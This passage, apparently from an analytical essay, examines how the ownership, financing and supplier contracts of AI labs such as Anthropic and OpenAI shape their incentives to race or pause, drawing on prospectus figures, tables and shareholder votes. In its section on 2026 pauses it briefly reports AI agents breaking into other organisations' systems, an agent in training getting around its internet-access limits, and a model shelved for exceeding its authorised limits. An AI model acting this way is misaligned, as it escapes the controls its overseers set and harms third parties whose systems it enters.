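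An expiry date that hands power to ordinary shareholders would not necessarily make a lab safer, though. Bebchuk and Kastiel want to protect investors from bad managers, while Anthropic's structure is justified as a way to protect the public from investors. The public instead needs someone who can replace founders who have stopped putting safety first. Anthropic's trust could try to do this through its four directors, but *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) calls the outcome of such a clash one of the murkier parts of the arrangement.

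Founders can also race for reasons other than money. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes Anthropic's belief that leading on safety requires building advanced models, not just writing about them. A founder convinced that a rival would handle powerful AI badly would see falling behind as a danger to the world. That founder might accept serious risks to stay ahead, as the more trusting lab does in Tan's model, whether or not they owned any shares.

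Outsiders can't easily tell this belief from ambition, and founders may not be able to either. In remarks that Anthropic published, its co-founder Chris Olah listed commercial survival, staying at the research frontier, geopolitics, pride and ambition as pressures on every lab, including his own. He concluded that AI needs critics outside those incentives. That is a reason to doubt that the good intentions of any insider, founder or employee, are enough.

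### What the labs did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause without a significant lead over competitors. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of quietly walking back other safety commitments and predicts that its governance will not hold up under real pressure.

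Anthropic was raising $30 billion around that time, but no public evidence shows that any investor asked for the change. It had no public shareholders, and the trust gained the right to elect most of its directors that same month. Previous versions of the policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust. A lab with unusual protection from investors still gave up its strongest promise of restraint. The new condition about competitors fits the belief that a safety-minded lab must stay near the front, but it would also suit an owner who only wanted Anthropic to win.

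The pauses came later in the year, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it reported that it had also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped more of its work after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access.

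No public evidence shows that investors requested or resisted any of these pauses. The pauses are also weak evidence that owners sacrificed their own interests for the public, because an owner with all their wealth in one lab would want to stop its agents from attacking other companies before lawsuits or new laws followed. In Gan's three-lab model, a lab delayed two weeks by a two-week pause would lose about 1.3% of its expected payoff, or roughly $11 billion for OpenAI at its March valuation. An undiversified owner might accept even a loss that large to avoid a small chance of ruin.

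OpenAI's staff had less at stake in August 2026 than in November 2023. In August, OpenAI completed its $7 billion purchase of employees' shares at the same valuation as in March, so the pause cost employees nothing on the shares they sold. Staff might react differently to a long pause that blocked a sale.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of a lab giving up a product. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. There is no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee made this decision, or that Microsoft, SoftBank or another shareholder tried to influence it. The case fits the argument that concentrated control allows restraint, but it does not prove that dispersed shareholders would have insisted on the release.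 They might also have wanted the delay, because an agent that exceeds its permissions is hard to sell to businesses.

The few public comments from investors reveal little about any private pressure. The Business Times reports that Byron Deeter of Bessemer Venture Partners, which has invested in Anthropic, played down the dangers described in Anthropic's draft prospectus and praised the company for disclosing them. He was defending an investment shortly before its listing, which is different from telling Anthropic to move faster.

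The best evidence of part-owners asking for restraint comes from employees. Many of those who signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 probably held shares in their labs. Their support for a slower pace could have been consistent with their financial interests. In Gan's model, a month's delay costs a lab 11 times as much if it slows down alone as if all the labs slow down together. An employee with all their wealth in one lab could therefore oppose a pause by that lab alone but favour one that also bound its rivals.

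Anthropic's leaders have taken a similar position. Amodei called for a slower industry in September, and ten days later Anthropic released what it described as its best model yet. Thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. That is consistent with sincere fear of a race, financial self-interest, and a belief that Anthropic must not fall behind. Employees' individual holdings are mostly private, so outsiders can't check whether the letter's signers still had fortunes at stake or had already sold their shares. There is also no public evidence that outside investors supported or opposed the letter.

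## Cloud companies and chip makers as investors

Founders, employees and venture funds profit from a lab mainly through its shares. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own shares too, but they also rent computing power to the labs, resell the labs' models and sell models of their own. These hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centres) can therefore gain in one part of their business and lose in another when a lab speeds up. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that its three cloud partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Chip makers such as Nvidia and Broadcom also invest in companies that buy their products.

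### Four interests in one sum

A cloud company's gain from a lab's decision has four parts:

H = sΔV + mΔC + fΔR + ΔO

The gain or loss to a cloud company that invests in a lab has four parts. The first is its stake in the lab, *s*, times the change in the lab's value. The second is the extra computing it sells to labs, Δ*C*, times its profit margin, *m*. The third is the extra sales of labs' models through its marketplace, Δ*R*, times the fee it keeps, *f*. The fourth, Δ*O*, is the change in the value of its own models, which usually falls when a lab wins their customers.

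Suppose a cloud company owns 14% of Lab A. As in the earlier example, Lab A speeds up and gains $100 billion in value, $10 billion of which it takes from the cloud company's own models. The faster race leads the labs to buy another $25 billion of computing from the company, which earns a hypothetical 30% margin on it. Another $20 billion of AI sales go through the company's marketplace, which charges a 15% fee. In the second column, a competitor, Lab B, speeds up instead and takes $30 billion in value from Lab A and $10 billion from the company's own models.

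| Interest | Lab A speeds up | Lab B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in Lab A | +$14.0bn | −$4.2bn |
| Profit on computing | +$7.5bn | +$7.5bn |
| Resale fees | +$3.0bn | +$3.0bn |
| Own models | −$10.0bn | −$10.0bn |
| Total | +$14.5bn | −$3.7bn |

The profit on computing is the same in both columns because any lab that races needs more computing. A supplier with no stake in a lab and no models of its own would gain whichever lab raced. The company in the table would also gain in either case if its margin on computing were above about 45%.

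Outsiders can't calculate the real margins because the prices are redacted in Anthropic's published contracts, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). At an assumed margin of 30%, Amazon would earn $33 billion over ten years from the $110 billion Anthropic has promised to spend with it. Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $161 billion at the listing price, so a 20% rise in that price would gain Amazon about as much as the contract's entire profit.

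Google owns a stake in Anthropic and also develops a leading model, Gemini. For every $10 of value that Anthropic loses to Gemini, Google's stake loses about $1.34. This common ownership effect is too small to weaken Google's incentive to compete by much.

### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic has promised to pay three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. The Google and Amazon minimums in the table come from the final prospectus, as reported by Lichtenberg. The Microsoft figure comes from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The averages spread each minimum evenly over its term.

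| Supplier | Minimum | Term | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | $1.4bn |
| Amazon | $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | $0.9bn |
| Microsoft | $44.9bn | November 2026 to May 2033 | $0.6bn |

According to Mint's *Explained*, Anthropic must pay Amazon the difference if it spends less than it promised, and it can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract. Its contract with Google has similar terms. The Google minimum grew by about $10 billion in under two months, from $111.1 billion in the draft described in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report from September. Anthropic pays only as suppliers deliver capacity, as Sean points out, so its payments will start below these averages and rise.

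Zinner puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $900 billion, and the three cloud contracts are less than a third of that. Anthropic has also agreed to pay about $161.2 billion to lease chips from Broadcom, and up to $120.5 billion for Nvidia chips that belong to SpaceX, the owner of xAI.

The cloud companies also sell Anthropic's Claude models to their own customers, keeping a fee and passing the rest to Anthropic. These sales brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44% between January and September 2026, according to Lichtenberg. The share was 48% in the first half of 2026, which implies about 40% in the third quarter.

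Cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's products they resold in 2025, according to a Reuters estimate in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). They may keep more now, because Anthropic's fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. If cloud companies received all of that increase, they kept about 35 cents per dollar, but the sales partners include other companies.

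### How fixed bills change the cost of a pause

A lab can pause its research and keep selling the models it already has. Anthropic used at least $5.9 billion of computing on training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That is almost $1 billion a month. Pausing this work would save Anthropic that amount each month if it paid only for the computing it used, but nothing if it owed the money anyway. If it owed the money anyway, the supplier would lose no revenue at first, and Anthropic would have one less financial reason to pause.

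A lab with fixed bills will find it harder to withdraw a model from sale, or to hold back a better one while customers leave for a rival. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can mostly cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June they were under contract for only about $10.8 billion of future services, a small fraction of what Anthropic has promised its suppliers. Anthropic told investors that to meet those commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

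Anthropic has enough cash to withstand a short interruption. Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to figures quoted by thezvi, and expected to keep about $117 billion from its November share sales. Together, these sums would cover that year's commitments about three and a half times.

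Anthropic's computing commitments look harder to meet in later years. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest computing deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver everything. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion equals about $67 billion a year. The commitments therefore add little to the cost of a pause of a few weeks, but they make a long period without growth very hard to afford.

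Anthropic has paused training even after it began signing large contracts. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company delayed the first stage of training for a new flagship model by more than a month while it improved its protection against theft. It also warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Theft would have hurt Anthropic itself, so the delay is weak evidence that it would accept such a delay to protect other people.

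### Microsoft's terms with OpenAI

Microsoft sells more computing to OpenAI than any other hyperscaler has publicly reported selling to a single lab. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports that Microsoft received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the quarter ending in September 2026, almost 11% of its sales. That total includes both payments for cloud services and a share of OpenAI's revenue, and Microsoft did not separate the two.

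When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In January 2026, according to Storyboard18's *Microsoft’s OpenAI bet drives $7.6 billion profit jump*, OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion that Microsoft's business customers had contracted to spend, or about $280 billion. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, which Microsoft put at 24% in September, is worth about $204 billion at OpenAI's March valuation.

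Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms in April 2026. OpenAI may now sell its products through any cloud, although they will normally appear first on Azure, according to Microsoft (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and in return no longer pays OpenAI a share of what it earns by reselling them. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its own revenue, reportedly 20%, though neither company has confirmed the figure.

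Microsoft receives a share of OpenAI's revenue, so it can gain from sales that leave OpenAI's shareholders worse off. If OpenAI makes another $1 billion of sales at a loss, Microsoft collects $200 million. These payments end in 2030, or earlier if they reach a cap, so Microsoft has a reason to want OpenAI's sales to come soon. That reason is weaker if the payments will reach the cap anyway, because faster sales would then only bring Microsoft the same money sooner.

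Under the previous terms, the payments would have stopped once an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built AGI, which gave Microsoft a small financial reason to prefer that AGI arrive later. eWeek's *Microsoft and OpenAI Rewrote Their Marriage Contract* reports that the payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress, so the April agreement removed that reason.

Microsoft also differs from Amazon and Google in how competition from the developer it invested in affects it. Microsoft develops its own models, but it also has a licence to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, so a better OpenAI model can improve Microsoft's products as well as compete with them. Anthropic's improvements to Claude bring no such benefit to Amazon's Nova models or Google's Gemini.

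### Chip makers that invest in their customers

In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion, according to tportal's *AI div spreman za izlazak na burzu?*. As part of the partnership, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity running on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also took part in OpenAI's March 2026 funding round.

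Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab, the lab spends all of it on the company's chips, and the chips cost $3 billion to make (an invented figure). If the lab fails and its shares become worthless, the chip maker has lost only $3 billion. It has in effect bought its stake at a 70% discount, which makes it easier to back a risky customer.

The discount disappears if the chip maker would have sold the same chips to someone else. In that case it has given up $10 billion of other sales and bears the full loss. Anthropic says that customer demand exceeds its computing capacity, and that the chip manufacturer TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand. While chips are scarce, a chip maker does not need to finance a lab to sell them.

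A chip maker that invests in an AI lab may want to influence which chips the lab uses. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. AMD committed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic receives and deploys AMD's chips, and it has already paid half. That arrangement rewards Anthropic for choosing AMD over Nvidia, whether or not Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI.

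### Money that comes back to the investor

In circular financing, an investor gives a company money that the company then spends on the investor's products. The investor reports higher sales, which may raise its share price, and the company appears to be growing quickly, which may raise the value of the investor's stake. The Decoder's *Anthropic plans to secure up to one million Google TPUs by 2026* describes this as a familiar pattern in the AI industry. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon recorded $62.9 billion in paper gains on its private investments between January and September 2026, mostly from Anthropic.

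Broadcom's agreement with Anthropic is the most direct of these circular deals. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash rent for its chips. Anthropic can't draw any of this financing as cash. Rijo reports that the notes carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. If a $1 billion note stayed unpaid for five years, Anthropic would owe about $1.56 billion.

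Anthropic's accounts fit the idea of circular financing better in 2025 than in 2026. In 2025 it earned $4.6 billion and spent $7.3 billion on computing, so investors had to cover the difference. In the first half of 2026 it earned $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion on computing, so customers were paying for its computing by then. At the end of June it still had more than nine-tenths of the $141.1 billion it had raised. It is less certain whether customers can pay for the far larger deliveries of computing to come.

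Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, examined these deals in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025). They studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the deals required labs to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud services. The staff did not accuse any company of breaking the law, but they warned that such partnerships could:

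- limit other companies' access to computing power and skilled engineers
- make it harder for a lab to move to another cloud
- give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that their competitors can't get

Anthropic's prospectus lists much the same dangers among its risk factors. It says that cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms and may favour competitors they have invested in, and that moving its work elsewhere would be costly and slow. Risk factors describe what might happen, so they do not prove that any cloud company has misused its position.

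Other critics worry more about financial stability. Lee Hepner of the newsletter BIG argues that because labs, cloud companies and chip makers depend on each other's payments, trouble at one could spread to all of them, according to *IPO Anthropic обнажило финансовую зависимость технологических гигантов друг от друга* (2026). Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI investment accounts for half of the growth in S&P 500 earnings per share. If a lab could not pay, its suppliers could lose their investment, a customer and the money the lab owes them.

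Circular financing can also speed up the race. A lab with no profits would normally have to persuade banks or outside investors that more data centres were worth the cost. A supplier has an extra reason to fund them because it also profits from them. The Bank for International Settlements paper that models AI investment as a race found that firms already invest too much relative to what society gets back, and supplier finance lets them invest more.

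### Whether a slower race would cost suppliers money

Suppliers need labs to buy computing, but they don't necessarily need labs to use it for building stronger models. Anthropic used at most 27% of its computing to serve paying customers in the first half of 2026, while demand exceeded what it could supply. Each dollar of that computing brought in almost $7 of revenue. If Anthropic moved a tenth of its research computing to serving customers, and that computing brought in revenue at the same rate, it would earn about $680 million more a month. Cloud companies would sell as much computing as before and collect more in resale fees.

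The gain would last only as long as customers stayed. According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus claims that its business will lose to rivals unless it can use AI to improve its own AI. A lab that cut research for a year might lose its customers to a better model. A cloud company that also resold that model would keep collecting fees. *Anthropic's IPO dreams may be eclipsed by the cloud*, an opinion article in The Business Times, argues that cloud companies can profit whether a business uses Claude, an older version of ChatGPT or a cheap Chinese model. On this view, they care more about how widely AI is used than about how fast the best model improves.

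Cloud companies and chip makers would probably tolerate a pause at one lab more readily than a pause at all of them. While computing capacity is scarce, another lab will rent whatever one lab gives up. If every lab cut its research, demand could fall well below supply. Existing contracts would protect suppliers for a while, but Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so suppliers could lose new orders long before the old contracts ended. This is a problem for the portfolio argument. In Gan's model, a limit on every lab reduces the danger most, but suppliers have more reason to oppose that limit than a pause at one lab.

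Fixed contracts also give suppliers a reason for caution, because they put the supplier in a position like a lender's. A lender gets only the agreed sum if the borrower does well and may get nothing if it fails. In the venture fund's gamble described earlier, moving fast triples the value of the lab's shares if it succeeds and ruins the lab if it fails. An investor that owns only shares would want at least a 33% chance of success before taking the gamble.

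Amazon has $161 billion in shares and, at the hypothetical 30% margin, would earn $33 billion in future profit from its contract. It would lose that profit if the lab were ruined, but the profit would not grow if the lab succeeded. Amazon would therefore want at least a 38% chance of success. Broadcom bought only about $1 billion of shares in November but would earn $48 billion from its leases at the same margin, so it would want at least about 96%. Both percentages would be lower if success brought new orders, or if the supplier could rent a failed lab's equipment to someone else.

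That caution extends to anything that might bankrupt the lab, but not to harm to outsiders that the lab survives. A supplier's caution about that kind of harm depends more on its other business, and hyperscalers have a lot of other business. Almost 90% of Microsoft's revenue in the latest quarter came from sources other than OpenAI.

Suppose the cloud company in the first table has other businesses worth $2 trillion. The accident in the original example destroyed $8 trillion of other companies' value, or about 8% of the stock market. If the cloud company's other businesses also fell 8%, it would lose $160 billion. At a probability of 1%, the expected loss is $1.6 billion, far less than the $14.5 billion it gains when Lab A speeds up. The company would object only if speeding up added at least about 9 percentage points to the chance of an accident. The whole-market owner objected at 0.375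 points, or at 1.125 if it also owned the chip and cloud companies that gained.

An AI accident might hurt cloud companies more than most, because governments could close data centres and customers could stop trusting AI. But even if the accident also wiped out the company's $140 billion stake in Lab A, the expected loss would rise to only $3 billion. When Lab B speeds up, the company loses money even if there is no accident. It would therefore have a commercial reason to favour restraint at Lab B, in which it owns no stake.

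These examples support the claim that a supplier gains from growth in demand for computing, and that its exposure to a disaster is usually too small to outweigh that gain. They do not show that suppliers want a reckless race. But a supplier has little reason to insist that labs use their computing for research when customers would pay for it.

### Influence through contracts

Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic that normally carry no vote, and Mint reports that Amazon has no board seat and is not allowed to send an observer. Amazon, Google and other suppliers get some influence through their contracts that their shares do not give them.

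| Supplier | Contract term | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Can make further financing depend on revenue targets | Rewards faster sales |
| Amazon | Provides up to $15bn in steps as Anthropic reaches set amounts of computing capacity | Rewards faster expansion |
| Broadcom | Charges 13% instead of 9% on notes issued during a breach of the agreement | Makes missed obligations more expensive |
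| SpaceX | Can end its supply on 90 days' notice from early 2027 | Can take computing away quickly |

Google's and Amazon's conditions reward growth directly, so a lab that held back a profitable model might miss a revenue target and lose access to the money. But only $10 billion remains under Google's financing agreement, and Anthropic can draw on perhaps $250 billion of its own. The conditions would matter much more to a lab short of cash, as Anthropic was in 2023.

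AI developers can replace an investor's money more easily than the computing it supplies. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic is struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly see it as a competitor. If Google gave its own researchers priority, Anthropic might develop its next model more slowly. The race as a whole would not slow down, because Google would use that computing for Gemini.

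SpaceX could act most abruptly. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing. Tom's Hardware adds that either side can cancel after the first few months. SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's rival xAI, will then be able to remove a large part of Anthropic's computing with three months' notice, a power that no outside shareholder in Anthropic has. Cancelling would lose SpaceX about $37 billion a year unless it found another customer or used the chips itself.

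Suppliers also depend on the labs. Amazon built its Rainier campus of data centres to train and run Anthropic's models, and would have trouble filling it quickly if Anthropic left. Cutting off such a large customer would be expensive. A supplier may have more influence when it offers help than when it makes threats. Microsoft's influence in OpenAI's 2023 crisis, for example, came from its offer to hire OpenAI's staff.

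A supplier could use the same kind of influence to make a lab more careful, for example by refusing to rent it computing power for a very large training run until outside evaluators had tested its previous model. This condition might avoid the worst of the antitrust problem that joint pauses face, because it would be part of one supplier's contract with one lab rather than an agreement between labs to slow down. But if Google or Microsoft imposed it on a competitor, the competitor could reasonably suspect sabotage. The condition would look fairer if the supplier applied it to its own models too.

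There is no public evidence that a supplier has asked for such a condition. Zinner notes that there is also no public evidence that suppliers have used their existing rights to pressure Anthropic in either direction. Much of the contracts is blacked out, so outsiders could easily miss either. A supplier's shareholders could ask it to add safety terms, and at Amazon and Microsoft, unlike at Google, every share carries one vote.

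## Index funds' indirect stakes and their votes on AI

Shareholders of Amazon and Microsoft could ask those companies to attach safety conditions to the computing they sell to labs. The largest outside shareholders of both companies are index fund managers, who are as close as any real investors come to the whole-market owner in the earlier example. Their funds already hold indirect stakes worth billions of dollars in Anthropic and OpenAI, through shares in the companies that invested in the labs.

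### Who votes an index fund's shares

A saver who invests in an S&P 500 fund owns part of the fund, and the fund owns the shares. The fund's manager normally votes those shares, and most savers never learn how. Amazon (2026) reports that BlackRock had sole power to vote about 90% of the Amazon shares it held at the end of 2023. Clients who keep their own voting rights presumably account for most of the rest.

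HoldingsIntel, a website that compiles big investors' quarterly filings, has more recent figures. On 30 September 2026, BlackRock held 747.9 million Amazon shares, about 7.0% of the company. State Street held 3.7%. Vanguard Capital Management, one of the units through which Vanguard has reported its holdings separately since January 2026, held 5.9%. Together the three held about 16.6% of Amazon, nearly twice the 8.8% that its founder, Jeff Bezos, held in February.

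An index fund has to hold a company's shares as long as the company stays in the index, even if the fund's manager dislikes how the company is run. The manager can vote the shares, talk to the directors, or do neither.

### A stake the size of a founder's, without the votes

BlackRock's funds and clients own 7.0% of Amazon, which owns 14.6% of Anthropic, so their indirect stake in Anthropic through Amazon is about 1%. The next table shows the same calculation for other indirect stakes.

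The figure for the Microsoft holding comes from Simply Wall St, a stock data site. The figure for the Alphabet holding is a rougher estimate. Alphabet (2026) reports that BlackRock holds 6.1% of its Class A shares, based on a February 2024 filing, and the table assumes BlackRock owns the same fraction of the non-voting Class C shares. The values use Anthropic's listing price and OpenAI's March valuation, and the last row assumes Amazon pays everything it has committed to OpenAI.

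| Route | BlackRock's share of the parent | Parent's share of the lab | Look-through stake | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon to Anthropic | 7.0% | 14.6% | 1.02% | $11bn |
| Alphabet to Anthropic | 5.7% | 13.4% | 0.76% | $8bn |
| Microsoft to OpenAI | 8.2% | 24% | 1.96% | $17bn |
| Amazon to OpenAI | 7.0% | 5.9% | 0.41% | $3.5bn |

BlackRock's clients therefore indirectly owned about 1.8% of Anthropic, roughly as much as each Anthropic founder owns, and about 2.4% of OpenAI.

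Unlike the founders, BlackRock's clients do not have most of their wealth in Anthropic. HoldingsIntel puts BlackRock's Amazon shares at $186.3 billion, or 2.7% of its reported holdings, which implies total holdings of about $6.9 trillion. BlackRock's indirect stakes in both labs come to roughly $40 billion, or 0.6% of that total, so losing them entirely would cost its clients less than an ordinary bad day on the stock market.

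Voting rights do not pass along the chain of ownership in the same way. Even if BlackRock owned all of Amazon, it would gain no ordinary vote at Anthropic, and owning all of Microsoft would not let it elect any of OpenAI's directors.

BlackRock could still try to influence how Amazon uses its contracts with Anthropic. But shareholders elect Amazon's directors, and the directors and managers decide what to sell and on what terms. Shareholder proposals are usually only requests, so a board can ignore even one that wins a majority. American rules also let companies keep proposals about ordinary business off the ballot. In 2026, Amazon excluded a request for a report on how immigration rules affected it, on the ground that managing its workforce was ordinary business. It could make a similar case against a proposal specifying when it should rent computing power to a lab.

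### What shareholders have asked for

The table lists AI-related proposals at the biggest technology companies between 2024 and 2026. Where shareholders had voted on the same request before, the previous year's result is in brackets. Most figures come from *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, and from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of Alphabet's filings.

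| Company and year | Request | Sponsor | Support | Without insiders' votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2024 | Report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | AFL-CIO, a union federation | 37.5% | About the same |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on whether customers misuse its AI and cloud services to violate human rights | A group of 60 shareholders | Over 26% | About the same |
| Amazon, 2026 | Explain how it will meet climate goals as AI uses more energy | Brian Kariger and Mercy Investment Services | 18.4% (20.1%) | At least 20% |
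| Alphabet, 2026 | Same climate request | Trillium | 7.3% (8.2%) | 22.6% |
| Meta, 2026 | Same climate request | Coalition led by As You Sow | 6.9% | At least 18% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 12.2% (12.3%) | 37.6% |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on risks from the data used to train AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 10.2% (9.9%) | At least 26% |
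| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | Vancity Investment Management | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on how it handles users' and cloud customers' data | Zevin Asset Management | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Make the audit committee responsible for AI oversight | Pension plan of the United Church of Canada | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on water use in AI development | Inspire Investing | 1.5% | 4.6% |

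The last column is an estimate. For Alphabet, it assumes that all holders of ten-vote shares voted against the proposal. The minimums for Meta and Amazon assume that Zuckerberg and Bezos voted against and that every other shareholder voted. If some did not, the supporters made up a larger fraction of those who did.

None of these proposals asks a company to slow down, limit the size of a training run, or report on the risk of a catastrophic accident. The audit committee proposal, which got little support, comes closest, because a committee responsible for AI could examine any of those things. At Amazon's 2025 meeting, shareholders also voted down a request for stronger board oversight of AI-related human rights risks, according to GeekWire.

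Some sponsors don't want the AI race to slow down. Andrea Ranger of Trillium, which took part in the climate campaign, said shareholders want a strategy that preserves "both climate goals and leadership in the AI economy" (Insurance Journal, 2026). The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, is concerned with how companies obtain and use other people's data. A company could grant every request in the table and still release its next model on schedule.

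Nobody has asked index investors to vote on racing itself, so the votes show only how investors respond to milder requests. Glass Lewis reports that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Support for proposals that came back in 2026 changed by less than two percentage points, so most of the latest fall probably came from new and less popular requests.

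One result in that average is misleading. Glass Lewis counts a proposal for Amazon to set up a worker-oriented advisory council on AI, which won 0.001% of the vote, as evidence that investors are reluctant to override boards. But the proposal does not appear among the shareholder items in Amazon's proxy statement, the document shareholders use when voting. Someone probably raised it at the meeting, after nearly everyone had voted. If there were ten AI proposals in 2026, excluding this one would raise the average to about 8.4%.

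### Founders' votes are only part of the explanation

In 2026, Page and Brin had 52.7% of Alphabet's votes and BlackRock had about 2.5%. But according to the estimates that exclude insiders' votes, every AI proposal at Alphabet would still have failed.

Alphabet's outside shareholders oppose the founders when they feel strongly enough. A proposal to give every share one vote won 31% of all votes and an estimated 96% of votes outside Class B. On the same ballot, about 59% of votes outside Class B did not support the executive pay programme, but only 11.5% supported having the audit committee oversee AI.

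Some investors may have considered the request unnecessary. Alphabet had set up a separate risk and compliance committee in October 2025, and its board cited the committee when opposing the proposal. The new committee met once that year, while the audit committee met 13 times. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits the proposal with prompting the company to act before the vote, but the order of events alone doesn't establish that.

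### How the largest managers voted

Each year, American funds must file their individual votes with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American market regulator. The vote totals at Alphabet also narrow down how the biggest managers could have voted. BlackRock last reported control of about 321 million Alphabet votes. If every Class B share opposed the proposal for equal voting rights, only about 166 million other votes opposed it or abstained, so BlackRock almost certainly supported it. The water proposal received only 185 million votes in favour, so BlackRock can't have cast all its votes for it unless its holding has shrunk a lot since 2024. The data and misinformation proposals received enough votes in favour that one or more of the big managers could have supported them.

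If the three largest asset managers had voted all their Amazon shares for the climate proposal, they would have supplied at least nine-tenths of its support. It is much more likely that at least one of them voted against it.

That would fit their broader record. Exame's *Acionistas cobram explicações de gigantes de tecnologia sobre IA e clima* (2026) reports that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have retreated from pressing companies on climate. In the 2024 proxy season, BlackRock supported about 4% of environmental and social proposals, and Vanguard supported none in the United States. Both said that many proposals were too prescriptive or had no clear connection to a company's financial value. A manager that applied the same financial test to AI would want evidence that a risk threatened the company itself, whereas the portfolio argument is about damage to other companies.

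Norway's sovereign wealth fund has gone further. On 4 June 2026, the day before Alphabet's meeting, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the fund was backing investors who wanted Alphabet to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services. The closest item on the ballot was probably the request about users' and cloud customers' data, which won an estimated 18.5% of votes outside Class B. Norway's fund invests one country's savings, so unlike BlackRock it doesn't have to satisfy thousands of clients with different politics. But its concern here was misuse by governments rather than the pace of AI development.

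Investors seem readier to support proposals about reported human rights abuses than proposals about catastrophes that haven't happened. A reported abuse gives a cautious fund manager something specific to cite. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) urges Microsoft's shareholders to back the human rights proposal again on 8 December 2026. One of its sponsors says that 56% of non-insider investors voted for a human rights assessment at the software company Palantir.

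The Microsoft proposal's sponsors hold more than $300 million of the company's shares, up from $80 million a year earlier but still less than 0.01% of the total. They can put a proposal on the ballot, but only managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard have enough votes to decide the outcome. Microsoft's board recommends that shareholders reject this proposal and the three other shareholder proposals on the ballot, according to *Microsoft Aktie* (2026).

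### New rules for proposals

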